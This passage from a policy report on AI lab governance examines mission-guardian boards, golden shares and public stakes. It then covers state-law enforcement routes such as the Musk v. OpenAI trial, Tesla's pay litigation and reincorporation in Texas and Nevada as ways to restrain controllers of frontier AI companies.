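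Several American states sold their Unilever shares in protest. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit with the licensee by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in both Israel and the territories, so the directors had brought about the opposite of what they intended.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022, settled that December and sued again in November 2024. They alleged Unilever had stopped paying them during the first case. In June 2025 Unilever also stopped funding Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the foundation's trustees were resisting an audit.

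Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, completing the separation in December 2025. The new owner changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. This disqualified the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign.

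By late January 2026 only the two directors appointed by the owner were left. Magnum reportedly planned to appoint a new independent chair, who would choose the other independent directors. Mittal and her former colleagues asked the court to let them challenge the bylaw changes, and the lawsuit was still going in May.

### The case for a kill switch

Critics of mission-driven boards usually fear that investors, partners and staff with shares will wear the boards down, leaving them to do too little. Fried and Reiter argue that such boards may also do too much. They worry about "self-appointed mission guardians", who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social purpose. Nobody can reward these guardians for achieving a goal as vague as benefiting humanity, or easily punish them for failing.

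For Fried and Reiter, the worst outcome is "double trouble", in which guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They count two cases, Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023. At OpenAI, Altman kept his job and several safety-minded researchers later left.

They think Anthropic's trust is less dangerous, mainly because a large enough majority of shareholders can abolish it, a power they call a kill switch. They doubt investors would use that power if humanity were in danger. The trust's purpose includes both investors' interests and the public's, and unlike OpenAI's foundation, it can't veto a merger.

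Ben & Jerry's is weaker evidence for this argument than it first appears. Fried and Reiter describe its directors as "fully insulated" from the owner, but Unilever appointed the chief executive, paid the bills and could sell the disputed business in Israel. Unilever's successor as owner then removed the directors by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter respond that the removal may have been illegal and that the directors had already done four years of damage. Still, the directors failed at their mission because they could announce a decision but not carry it out. Directors with more power might have hurt Unilever more, but sales in Israel would not have become permanent.

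The size of the damage is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same week, and the headline of the article they cite blames rising commodity prices. Gioino gives a figure of $20–26 billion over the following months, which would include the effect of everything else that happened to Unilever. (Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

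Novo Nordisk and Hershey don't fit the argument well, because their investors can't dismiss the guardians either, yet neither company has suffered a similar collapse. Fried and Reiter set them aside because both guardians need the company's profits to pay for their charitable work, so they want much the same as other shareholders. That distinction is fair, but it means that guardians are risky mainly when their purpose conflicts with profit, which is also the only time an AI lab would need them.

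In 2023, a kill switch would have given OpenAI's investors a legal way to do what they achieved through pressure. The company might have avoided several chaotic days, but only because its directors would have been less willing to challenge Altman.

Anthropic's kill switch has also changed since the paper appeared. Fried and Reiter expected the founders' ability to block its use to shrink as the company issued more shares, but the founders' special share may now let them block it alone. The paper also counted a requirement for extra support on certain board decisions as a protection for investors, and Anthropic has since dropped that requirement. A kill switch could be useful against trustees under a chief executive's influence, but not if the chief executive's allies can block its use. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's design had not yet been tested.

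### What let some guardians act

The four guardians differed in what they could do without the company's help.

| Guardian | Directors it could choose | Source of its money | Supervisor | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | All except those elected by employees | Its own investment company | Danish Business Authority | Replaced seven directors |
| Hershey's school trust | All | Mainly Hershey shares | Pennsylvania's attorney general and courts | Tried to sell, but the state stopped it |
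| Tata's trusts | A third by right, with most of the shareholder vote | Mainly Tata dividends | Indian authorities and courts | Backed the chairman's removal, which lasted |
| Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Only their own successors | The owner | None, apart from the courts | The owner went around them, then removed them |

Control of appointments made the biggest difference. The foundation at Novo Nordisk and the trusts at Tata could replace the people they disagreed with. Ben & Jerry's directors controlled most of the seats on their own board, but that board had no power over the chief executive. OpenAI's foundation has appointment powers much closer to those of Novo Nordisk's foundation, while the majority held by Anthropic's trust depends on one contested seat.

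How long a guardian can keep up a fight depends on its money and staff. Novo Holdings employs professional investors who follow Novo Nordisk closely, so the foundation did not have to rely on the directors' account. Ben & Jerry's directors depended on their opponent for fees, charitable funds and a press office. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic pays its trust a modest amount for expenses. The trust would be safer with several years of funding in an account that Anthropic could not freeze.

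A supervisor doesn't make a guardian act, and at Hershey the supervisor stopped the guardian from acting. A supervisor is mainly useful for preventing guardians from abandoning their duties or being pushed out, as Ben & Jerry's directors were. Those directors had to sue their owner themselves, and they had lost their seats before a judge ruled on whether the owner could remove them.

Short terms for a company's directors help its guardian. Novo Nordisk's shareholders elect directors for about a year at a time, so the foundation can soon replace one who resists it. Short terms for the guardians themselves make them easier to replace, which is dangerous if the company has any say in replacing them. Magnum, which owns Ben & Jerry's, imposed a nine-year limit on the brand's board members during a lawsuit and applied it to past service, which removed Magnum's main critic. The limit would have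 been sensible if Ben & Jerry's had adopted it in 2000.

### When one person leads both

A foundation can prevent a founder from controlling a company and still concentrate power in someone else. Sørensen was Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, has chaired its foundation since 2018, and has also chaired the company since November 2025. If he chairs the company badly, the foundation has enough votes to replace him, but he leads the foundation's meetings.

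The other members of the foundation's board can outvote him, so he does not have sole control. He also gave up the chair of Novo Holdings, promised to look after all shareholders and plans to stay for only two or three years. According to BioSpace, he told investors that this was not the kind of governance "that we want for the future". But these limits depend largely on his own restraint and on colleagues who have just backed him in a dispute, and the independent directors who might have objected have left.

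Tata had a similar overlap in 2016, when Ratan Tata led both the trusts and the holding company after Mistry's removal. In 2022 Tata Sons changed its rules to bar anyone from chairing both. OpenAI has no publicly known rule of this kind, and Bret Taylor chairs both of its boards. Altman, the chief executive, also sits on both, so a rule for an AI lab should go further than Tata's and keep the chief executive off the foundation's board.

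## Golden shares: a veto held by a government or guardian

A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions whatever the other shareholders want. Governments have used such shares to keep a say in companies they were selling, and a few private trusts and foundations hold them to protect a company's purpose. OpenAI's foundation has a similar veto over six kinds of decision, but unlike the holder of a plain golden share, it can also replace the company's directors.

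### How the veto works

The charter lists decisions, called reserved matters, that the company may not take without the holder's written consent. The charter also has to protect this list, or the other shareholders could delete it. Delaware law helps by giving a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights.

A merger can get around a golden share's right to vote on changes to its own terms. In 1989 Delaware's Court of Chancery held that shareholders with a class vote on changes to their rights could not vote as a class on a merger that replaced their shares. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court allowed a class vote in a similar case because the charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". A golden share needs the same wording. It also needs to mention reincorporation in another state, which The Trade Desk's two-thirds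 voting rule did not.

A golden share adds its holder to the people who must agree on the listed matters and leaves all other decisions unchanged. If one founder controls both the votes and the board, and someone else holds the golden share, selling the company takes two people instead of one, but dismissing the founder is as hard as before.

People who can choose a company's directors can act through them to dismiss the chief executive, order an inquiry or cancel a project. A veto holder can get these results only by bargaining when the company wants consent for something else. A veto also works only when somebody proposes a decision that the holder can refuse. Selling a company takes contracts, a board resolution and usually a shareholder vote, so the holder will hear about it. A chief executive can give an instruction to a model without any of these steps, so the holder may not find out.

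### Britain and the European court

The British government introduced golden shares in the 1980s while privatising state companies. A typical one had a face value of £1 and stopped anyone from owning more than 15% of the company without a minister's consent. Britain has one in the defence company BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales, as Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) note in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*.

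Ministers could also give up this protection early. The golden share in the carmaker Jaguar was meant to prevent a takeover until the end of 1990, but the government waived it in October 1989. Within days, Ford had agreed to buy the company.

The European Court of Justice struck down many golden shares because they discouraged investment from other member states. It ruled against France's share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine in 2002 and against Britain's share in the airport operator BAA in 2003. Britain had argued that BAA's restrictions were ordinary terms of company law, which investors accepted when they bought the stock. The court held that they were still restrictions imposed by a state.

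Belgium won its case because its shares in two gas and pipeline companies let a minister oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, within strict deadlines and for reasons that a court could review. The French minister, by contrast, could refuse approval without meeting any published test. These rulings rest on the free movement of capital in Europe and don't bind an American lab, but Belgium's conditions are a good model for limiting whoever holds a veto.

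In June 2010, Portugal Telecom's shareholders voted to sell the company's stake in a Brazilian mobile operator to Spain's Telefónica for €7.15 billion, with about 74% of votes in favour. The Portuguese government used its golden share to block the sale. Eight days later the European court ruled that the share was illegal, and less than a month after the veto the company agreed to sell for €7.5 billion.

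### China's 1% stakes

Chinese authorities have taken small stakes, often called special management shares, in internet companies. In April 2021 a state-owned investor, part-owned by a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. It also filled one of the subsidiary's three board seats. In 2020 another state-backed investor bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company.

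A board seat deals with the main weakness of a pure veto, because a director sees plans early and can object before anyone signs a contract. One director in three can't win a vote alone, but the other two would be unwise to ignore a colleague sent by the regulator, which can fine the company or remove its apps from stores. Much of the state's influence therefore comes from powers it would have without the shares, and a charity with the same 1% stake and board seat would have far less influence.

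### The American share in U.S. Steel

In June 2025 President Donald Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion, after his predecessor had blocked the deal. One condition was a golden share for the government. It pays no dividends, carries no general vote and can't pass to anyone else, but it lets the government appoint and remove one director. Combining the list in Friedman and colleagues with further details in Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), the company needs consent to:

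- reduce or delay about $11 billion of promised investment
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or reincorporate abroad
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- buy a competing American business
- close or idle certain plants
- cut employees' base salaries before the end of 2030
- take certain decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

The charter gives these rights to Trump by name. While he is president, the company needs "the written consent of Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" (quoted in *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, Associated Press, 2025). The White House said the share belonged to "whoever the president is", but under any other president the charter has the Treasury and Commerce departments exercise the consent rights.

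In November 2025 Trump delegated the consent rights to William Kimmitt, an under secretary at the Commerce Department. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), he also made David Shapiro, a lawyer in the same department, the government's director. Both men keep these roles while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise.

The administration had already used the share as a threat. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois but keep paying its roughly 800 workers there. It reversed the decision on September 19. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (2025), the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". U.S. Steel would not discuss that account.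 The protection lasts until 2027 for Granite City and until 2035 for other plants.

The share also affected pay talks with the United Steelworkers union in 2026. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said it gave the union leverage over issues that are normally hard to bargain over, because US Steel already needed permission to move jobs abroad. But the share doesn't stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). The two sides reached a tentative agreement in November that covers more than 10,000 workers and includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). It is hard to tell how much the share contributed to those terms.

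### Moving control from one person to another

Nippon Steel still owns all of U.S. Steel and runs it from day to day, but Trump alone can veto decisions on the reserved matters. David McCall, then the union's president, said in 2025 that Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

A veto can also give its holder influence over matters outside its scope, because a company that badly wants consent may offer something unrelated in exchange. A frontier AI lab might offer early access to a new model or weaker limits on police and military use. A golden share held personally by a president would restrain the lab's founder, but it would also strengthen someone who already commands the armed forces and whose government can regulate the lab and buy its products.

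The arrangement for later presidents is only slightly safer. It requires the consent of two departments, but the president can dismiss the heads of both. The added safety is that more officials would have to take part, and any of them could object or keep a record. A better holder of the golden share would be a body whose members no single person can dismiss, with Belgian-style deadlines and court review. It should also publish each request for consent and its answer, so that outsiders could spot consent given in exchange for something else.

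### Reuters and steward-owned companies

When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it created a single Founders Share to protect its independence. A separate company held the share, and its trustees had to uphold a set of principles. The first was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction". No shareholder could normally own 15% or more, and if anyone tried to take control, the trustees could use the Founders Share to outvote everybody else.

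In 2007 the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business, which the first principle seemed to rule out. The trustees approved the deal and exempted Woodbridge from the 15% limit in return for its commitment to support the principles. Their chair, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive alone.

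The trustees may have been right about the business, and the Founders Share still exists at Thomson Reuters. But their main task was to keep any single owner from taking control, and they gave it up when refusing looked expensive. A lab's guardian could face the same argument. If a lab were running out of money and its only rescuer wanted control, the guardian could veto the deal, but the lab would still need money.

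Some steward-owned companies, which separate voting rights from profits, use a narrower veto. In one common version, people active in the business hold 99% of the votes, and an outside foundation holds the other 1% and can block a sale of the company or a change to these rules. Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, adopted a version of this in 2018, with the Purpose Foundation holding the veto. The foundation needs few staff because it only has to decide a couple of simple questions. But its veto doesn't prevent one founder from holding most of the other 99% of the votes.

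### Should governments own part of AI labs?

The U.S. Steel share was the first of more than a dozen direct stakes the Trump administration has taken in companies, according to the American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. In June 2026 Trump spoke of making the public "a partnership in this revolution", Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. But the main proposals for AI companies involve ordinary equity instead of a golden share.

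The largest proposed government stake comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would take 50% of every "systemically important" AI company (Wu, 2026, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*). A fund overseen by a seven-member commission would hold the shares and make payments to the public, and the government would get votes and board seats. Sam Altman suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company by early July (2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*).

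These stakes would affect founders very differently. If a fund receives a fraction *q* of every class of shares, each existing holder's portion of the vote is multiplied by 1 − *q*. The table applies this to the founders' votes described earlier.

| | Votes now | With a 5% public stake | With a 50% public stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 60.8% | 57.8% | 30.4% |
| Musk at SpaceX | 82.4% | 78.3% | 41.2% |

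The fund would need about 18% of Meta to end Zuckerberg's voting majority. At Anthropic, a stake of only Class A shares would not dilute the founders' special share, and at OpenAI the foundation would still appoint the board. Altman's 5% would therefore share some of the profits but hardly change who controls the companies, while Sanders's plan would make the government the largest voter at both companies in the table. If the commission decides by simple majority, four of its members could decide how to cast the government's votes.

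Supporters see a public stake as a fair return for citizens and a source of accountability. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) argues that a plan passed by Congress would be more transparent and subject to conflict-of-interest rules. It quotes Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who cite public pension funds and the sovereign wealth funds of Norway, Abu Dhabi and Alaska as precedents.

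Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that the large oil holdings of Norway's sovereign wealth fund have not made oil companies greener, and that the government's dependence on those companies has held back its own climate policy. A government partly funded by AI profits might likewise hesitate to slow a lab down. The article recommends using separate means to share the wealth and to steer the companies. A golden share with no economic rights fits that advice, because its holder earns nothing by approving a lab's decisions.

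Other objections apply to any government share. The R Street Institute complains in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every big advance in information technology brings calls for central control in the name of safety or fairness. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies could challenge a compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Voluntary stakes avoid that problem but raise doubts about the company's motives. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might be hoping to befriend Trump or win government contracts.

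### A share held by citizens

A golden share could represent the public without being held by a government. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) suggests giving one to a perpetual purpose trust run by a committee. The committee's members would be either drawn by lot as a representative sample of the public or elected by stakeholders.

Seger and colleagues define a golden share as one that can outvote all the others, which is stronger than a veto. Its holder could presumably elect every director, whereas Anthropic's Class T share elects only most of them. The committee holding the golden share would therefore control the lab, so its size and rules would matter a great deal. Seger and colleagues give the idea a single sentence and don't specify either.

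One big advantage of drawing members by lot, rather than letting trustees choose their successors, is that the chief executive has no say in who comes next. The size of the committee also matters. If 30% of the public admire a founder enough to support them in any dispute, such people would hold a majority on a random committee of five about 16% of the time, and on a committee of 15 about 5% of the time.

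Most members chosen this way would know little about AI, so they would depend on whoever briefed them. If the lab wrote the briefings, it could lead an honest committee to a bad decision, so the trust would need its own staff and money. Elections could bring in more knowledgeable people, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a stakeholder. If the lab's users could vote, many might ask the lab's chatbot about the candidates.

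Seger and colleagues also describe a compromise in which a randomly chosen body elects board members from a list of nominees. Public officials such as state governors could draw up the list. This would let ordinary people choose board members without having to run a technology company.

### Five reserved matters for an AI lab

Halden AI is a fictional company whose chief executive, Mara Lind, secretly used several thousand copies of its newest model. The company could adopt a golden share with these five reserved matters. Model weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

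| Reserved matter | What would need consent | A way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of control | A merger, a sale of most assets, or a share transfer that takes anyone past 30% of the votes | Several shareholders secretly agree to vote together |
| Transfer of model weights | Copying a frontier model's weights to machines that Halden doesn't control | Halden keeps the weights but gives one customer unlimited use |
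| Removal of the safety committee | Abolishing it, dismissing a member or narrowing its powers | Managers stop sending it information |
| Change of purpose | Amending the purpose in the charter | Managers ignore the purpose |
| New voting shares | Issuing shares with votes, or adding votes to existing shares | A founder collects proxies from other shareholders |

The rules should also cover Halden's subsidiaries, or Lind could move a model into a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary. The fifth rule still lets Halden raise money by selling nonvoting shares.

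Even if all five rules worked perfectly, they would not apply to Lind's project, because nothing leaves the company and the safety committee keeps its members. She could also order engineers to train a model that secretly favours her, move the head of security to another job, or release a model before the committee has finished testing it, all without asking the golden share's holder.

Halden could catch more of this by requiring the holder's consent for things it has to do regularly. If Lind's contract ran for one year and renewing it were a reserved matter, the holder could end her time as chief executive by refusing to renew. If her authority to start very large computing jobs lapsed every three months, she would have to explain her plans before regaining it, although this would not have stopped a project that lasted five weeks. These rules would also give the holder something close to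 control of the company. If one person held the share, Halden would only replace one powerful individual with another, so a refusal to renew should need the votes of several people whom neither Lind nor any single official can replace.

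## Courts, attorneys general and the choice of state

A limit on a controller works only if someone can enforce it. If Halden AI sold itself without the consent its charter required, the holder of the golden share would have to go to court. For most other rules, the right to sue belongs to shareholders or, where a charity is involved, to a state attorney general. Enforcement depends heavily on the state of incorporation, which a controller may be able to change.

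### Enforcing a public purpose

Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's commercial arm, must balance profit against wider interests, but only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock can sue over that balance. At a listed company, the threshold is $2 million worth of stock if that is less than 2%.

Other rules in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter make these suits hard to win. Owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest in balancing decisions, so a founder with billions at stake may still count as disinterested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Most large companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for other breaches of duty, so a successful suit would usually bring no money. The company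 must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but it doesn't have to make the report public.

A lab could strengthen all of this with a charter that requires it to publish the report every year and pay for an outside audit of it, and that treats neglect of the lab's purpose as a breach of the duty of loyalty.

No shareholder is known to have won a suit over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Delaware created this type of company in 2013, and its courts first ruled on the directors' duties on July 29, 2026, deciding against the shareholders (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*).

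The company, MPower, lends to international students. In January 2025 it was about to break a promise to its lenders to keep at least $17 million in cash. Two funds that already owned about 25% of its stock offered $20 million if they could convert nearly $109 million of its debt into shares. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and end up with almost 85% of the company. Holders of more than half of the stock asked for a vote, but a committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one.

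Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued. Cook (2026) dismissed the case before trial in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*. Directors selling control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best price for shareholders, but he held that this duty doesn't bind directors who must also weigh other interests. For the case to proceed, the shareholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee was badly informed about all three interests, and they had complained only about the price. They could have demanded the company's internal records before suing but hadn't.

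The ruling should help a lab's directors refuse a rich buyer they consider dangerous, but it gives similar protection to directors who hand over control. The two funds gained the right to appoint seven MPower directors and to veto the hiring and firing of managers, without a vote by the other owners. A lab running out of money could pass to a new controller in the same way. Cook left open whether courts should examine such deals more strictly, but said this one would almost certainly have survived stricter review.

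### Charities and the attorney general

A charity has no shareholders, so the attorney general acts for the public. In most states, the attorney general can demand a charity's records, sue to recover misused assets and ask a court to remove directors. These powers gave California and Delaware the leverage to set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring.

States limit who can sue over how a charity is run, to protect charities from harassment. Donors usually can't sue because an unrestricted gift leaves them with no say over the money. Competitors have no legal interest in a charity's assets, so they have to lobby. In December 2024, for example, Meta urged California's attorney general to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company (The Markup, 2025).

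Attorneys general are a weaker check on the other labs. No charity controls Meta or SpaceX, and Anthropic's trust agreement leaves enforcement to the company and certain shareholders. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke any Delaware company's charter for abusing its powers, but that remedy would be too drastic for settling who should run a working AI lab.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested whether a donor could enforce a charity's obligations in place of the attorney general. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California, arguing that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had broken the trust's terms by becoming a closed, profit-seeking business. He also claimed fraud and unjust enrichment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing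 case against OpenAI*, he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from OpenAI's board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

Musk also asked California's attorney general to let him sue on the state's behalf. The office refused in April 2025. It said that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for his own use, and that a person suing for the state should normally have "no personal stake in the relief sought" (MLex, *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI*, 2025). In June the office declined to reconsider.

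The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case went on. She said fairness would favour Musk if his gifts had created a trust, but that it was uncertain whether they had. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor can't control a nonprofit's decision to convert.

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Her order, published on FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman* (2026), explains why Musk could sue as a donor. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a special interest in the trust, and in 2005 an appeal court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, over a professorship it had paid for. Musk said he had given money on the condition that OpenAI stay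 a nonprofit and share its technology openly. If so, he was in the same position as the 2005 donor. OpenAI objected that his money had passed through intermediary funds that legally owned it. The judge replied that accepting this argument would reduce the number of people able to enforce many charitable trusts.

Some of the evidence was awkward for OpenAI. In November 2017, Greg Brockman, who had just assured Musk of his support for the nonprofit, wrote in his private notes that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

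After a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, May 18, 2026, and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form published by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a trust. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Gonzalez Rogers told the court that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, and Fortune (2026) noted that an appeal on such a factual question would be difficult.

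The time limit matters for other labs because companies tend to drift from their purpose in stages, and a donor who waits until the harm is obvious may sue too late. Fraud claims in California expire three years after the victim discovers the facts, or should have discovered them. Musk therefore had to show that he had no good reason to suspect OpenAI before August 2021. But Altman had sent him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment was public in 2019. If he had sued then, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in charge.

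California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, which is much better suited to challenging gradual changes. Donors could get some of the same protection through a contract that required the charity to notify them of every transfer of major assets or voting power, and that started a new period for suing with each notice.

Musk was also a poor stand-in for the public. He once wanted control of OpenAI, and he now controls a rival. Such a case may be out of reach for any private person without $38 million at stake and a competitor's budget, but a victory would have strengthened Musk's position by weakening OpenAI.

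### Musk's pay at Tesla

A second case, in which Musk was a defendant, concerned when a minority shareholder counts as a controller. In 2018 Tesla gave him share options potentially worth about $56 billion. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued in Delaware on the company's behalf.

Musk held about 22% of the votes at the time, and Delaware law normally presumes that a shareholder with that stake doesn't control the company. But in January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ruled that he had controlled this decision. He was chief executive and chairman, he had close ties to directors who were supposed to bargain with him, and he largely set the terms and timing. Mondaq cites her view that his position created a "distortion field" around the board.

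Courts usually defer to a board, but when a controller is on the other side of a deal, the controller may have to show that both the process and the price were fair. McCormick treated Musk as a controller, and he could not show this. She also found that Tesla had misled shareholders about the directors' independence before the shareholders approved the award, and she cancelled it. Tesla held a second vote in June 2024, and the holders of most of the shares not tied to Musk again voted for the award. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, McCormick ruled that a vote after the judgment could not fix the problem and that Tesla's new disclosures were also misleading.

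Delaware's Supreme Court restored the award on December 19, 2025. It held that cancellation was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and it awarded Tornetta $1 in damages. The justices had "varying views" on whether Musk had done anything wrong, according to the opinion as quoted by O'Connell (2025) in *Current Month (December 2025)*. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, by the lawyers Bell, Kristy and Grasso, therefore lists the meaning of "controlling stockholder" among the questions the court left open.

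By then Tesla had offered Musk two other awards. The first, a $29 billion substitute for his original award, became largely redundant once the original was restored, and O'Kane (2025), in *Elon Musk's $56B Tesla pay package restored by Delaware Supreme Court*, expected Tesla to withdraw it. Shareholders approved the second in November 2025 with more than 75% of the votes cast. It is worth up to about $1 trillion if Tesla's market value reaches $8.5 trillion and the company meets a series of operating targets, and it could raise Musk's stake to roughly a quarter. Share awards are therefore also a way to acquire control, and boards of AI labs should judge them as such.

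### Delaware's 2025 amendments

Delaware's legislature had already dealt with the question that the Supreme Court avoided. Amendments passed in March 2025 introduced the current test for a controlling stockholder, which requires a minority holder to have at least a third of the votes, so Musk would not have met it with 22%.

The amendments also make a controller's deals easier to defend. Previously, courts deferred to such a deal only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Now either approval is enough, unless the deal takes the company private. The law also presumes that most directors who meet a stock exchange's independence test are independent, and it lets shareholders inspect fewer records. Simmerman and colleagues note that Delaware's Supreme Court has upheld the new rules on deals.

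The new definition changes little for Zuckerberg, because he has an outright majority. The easier approval route matters more, since he also elects the directors who would sit on the independent committee. Sam Altman owes duties as an officer and director of OpenAI, but he has no direct equity, so he can't be a controlling stockholder under the definition, however much the staff and the models depend on him.

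### Texas and Nevada

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, such as voting rights and directors' duties, wherever its offices are. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after losing the pay case, and Tesla followed in June with its shareholders' approval. Sherman and Neely (2025), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk's 2018 Equity Award*, say that the judgment contributed to a wider departure of companies from Delaware, which lawyers call "DExit". Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, later chose Texas, while Dropbox and the games company Roblox chose Nevada.

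Texas passed a law in May 2025 that lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of its stock, for shareholders who want to sue on its behalf. Tesla set its minimum at 3% within days. At its share price that month, a shareholder or group would have needed more than $30 billion of stock to bring the kind of case that Tornetta brought with nine shares. SpaceX, as a listed Texas company, can use the same rule.

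Nevada limits which shareholder claims can succeed more than it limits who can sue. Its law generally makes directors liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. Under a 2025 amendment, a controlling shareholder's only duty is essentially not to pressure directors into breaching theirs.

### Can a controller choose the law?

A controller who dislikes one state's rules can propose moving the company to another, have a friendly board approve the move and then supply the votes. TripAdvisor's controller, Greg Maffei, did this in 2023 with a proposed move to Nevada, although most of the other shareholders who voted opposed it. Some of them sued, arguing that he gained protection from lawsuits at their expense. In February 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that the board's decision deserved ordinary deference because the move would not help him escape any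 pending or threatened lawsuit. A controller is therefore safest moving the company before any dispute begins.

A company's controller may be able to get a friendlier law just by threatening to leave the state. Delaware earns a large part of its budget from company fees. Its legislature passed the 2025 amendments within two months of reports that Meta was considering a move, and Zuckerberg got a friendlier law without moving the company.

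Moving a company to another state requires a shareholder vote, which is usually cited as a safeguard but does not constrain a controller who already has enough votes, as at Meta and SpaceX. It was a partial check at Tesla, where Musk held a minority stake and had to persuade other investors. Anthropic is better protected because its board must approve a move before shareholders vote, and the trust elects most of the board, though the founders' company could carry the shareholder vote. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints every director, so investors could not move the company against the foundation's wishes.

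Regulators can also attach conditions that continue to apply if the company reincorporates in another state. OpenAI's memorandum is an agreement with California, so it would still bind the company if it reincorporated in Texas. The table shows what would happen to the main protections if a lab left Delaware.

| Protection | After the move |
| --- | --- |
| Federal disclosure rules and stock exchange rules | Continue while the company stays listed |
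| Agreements with attorneys general | Continue on their own terms |
| Special shares, vetoes and sunset clauses | Continue only if the new charter repeats them |
| Duty to balance profit and public purpose | The new state's version applies, if the company keeps this status |
| Delaware's rules on controllers' deals | End for future deals |
| A small shareholder's right to sue for the company | Depends on the new state and the new bylaws |

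If a lab changes its state of incorporation, the protections most likely to disappear are those that restrain a controller through the courts. Its first charter could prevent this by requiring a separate vote of the ordinary shareholders, or the consent of its trust or foundation, before any such change.

### Laws aimed at AI companies

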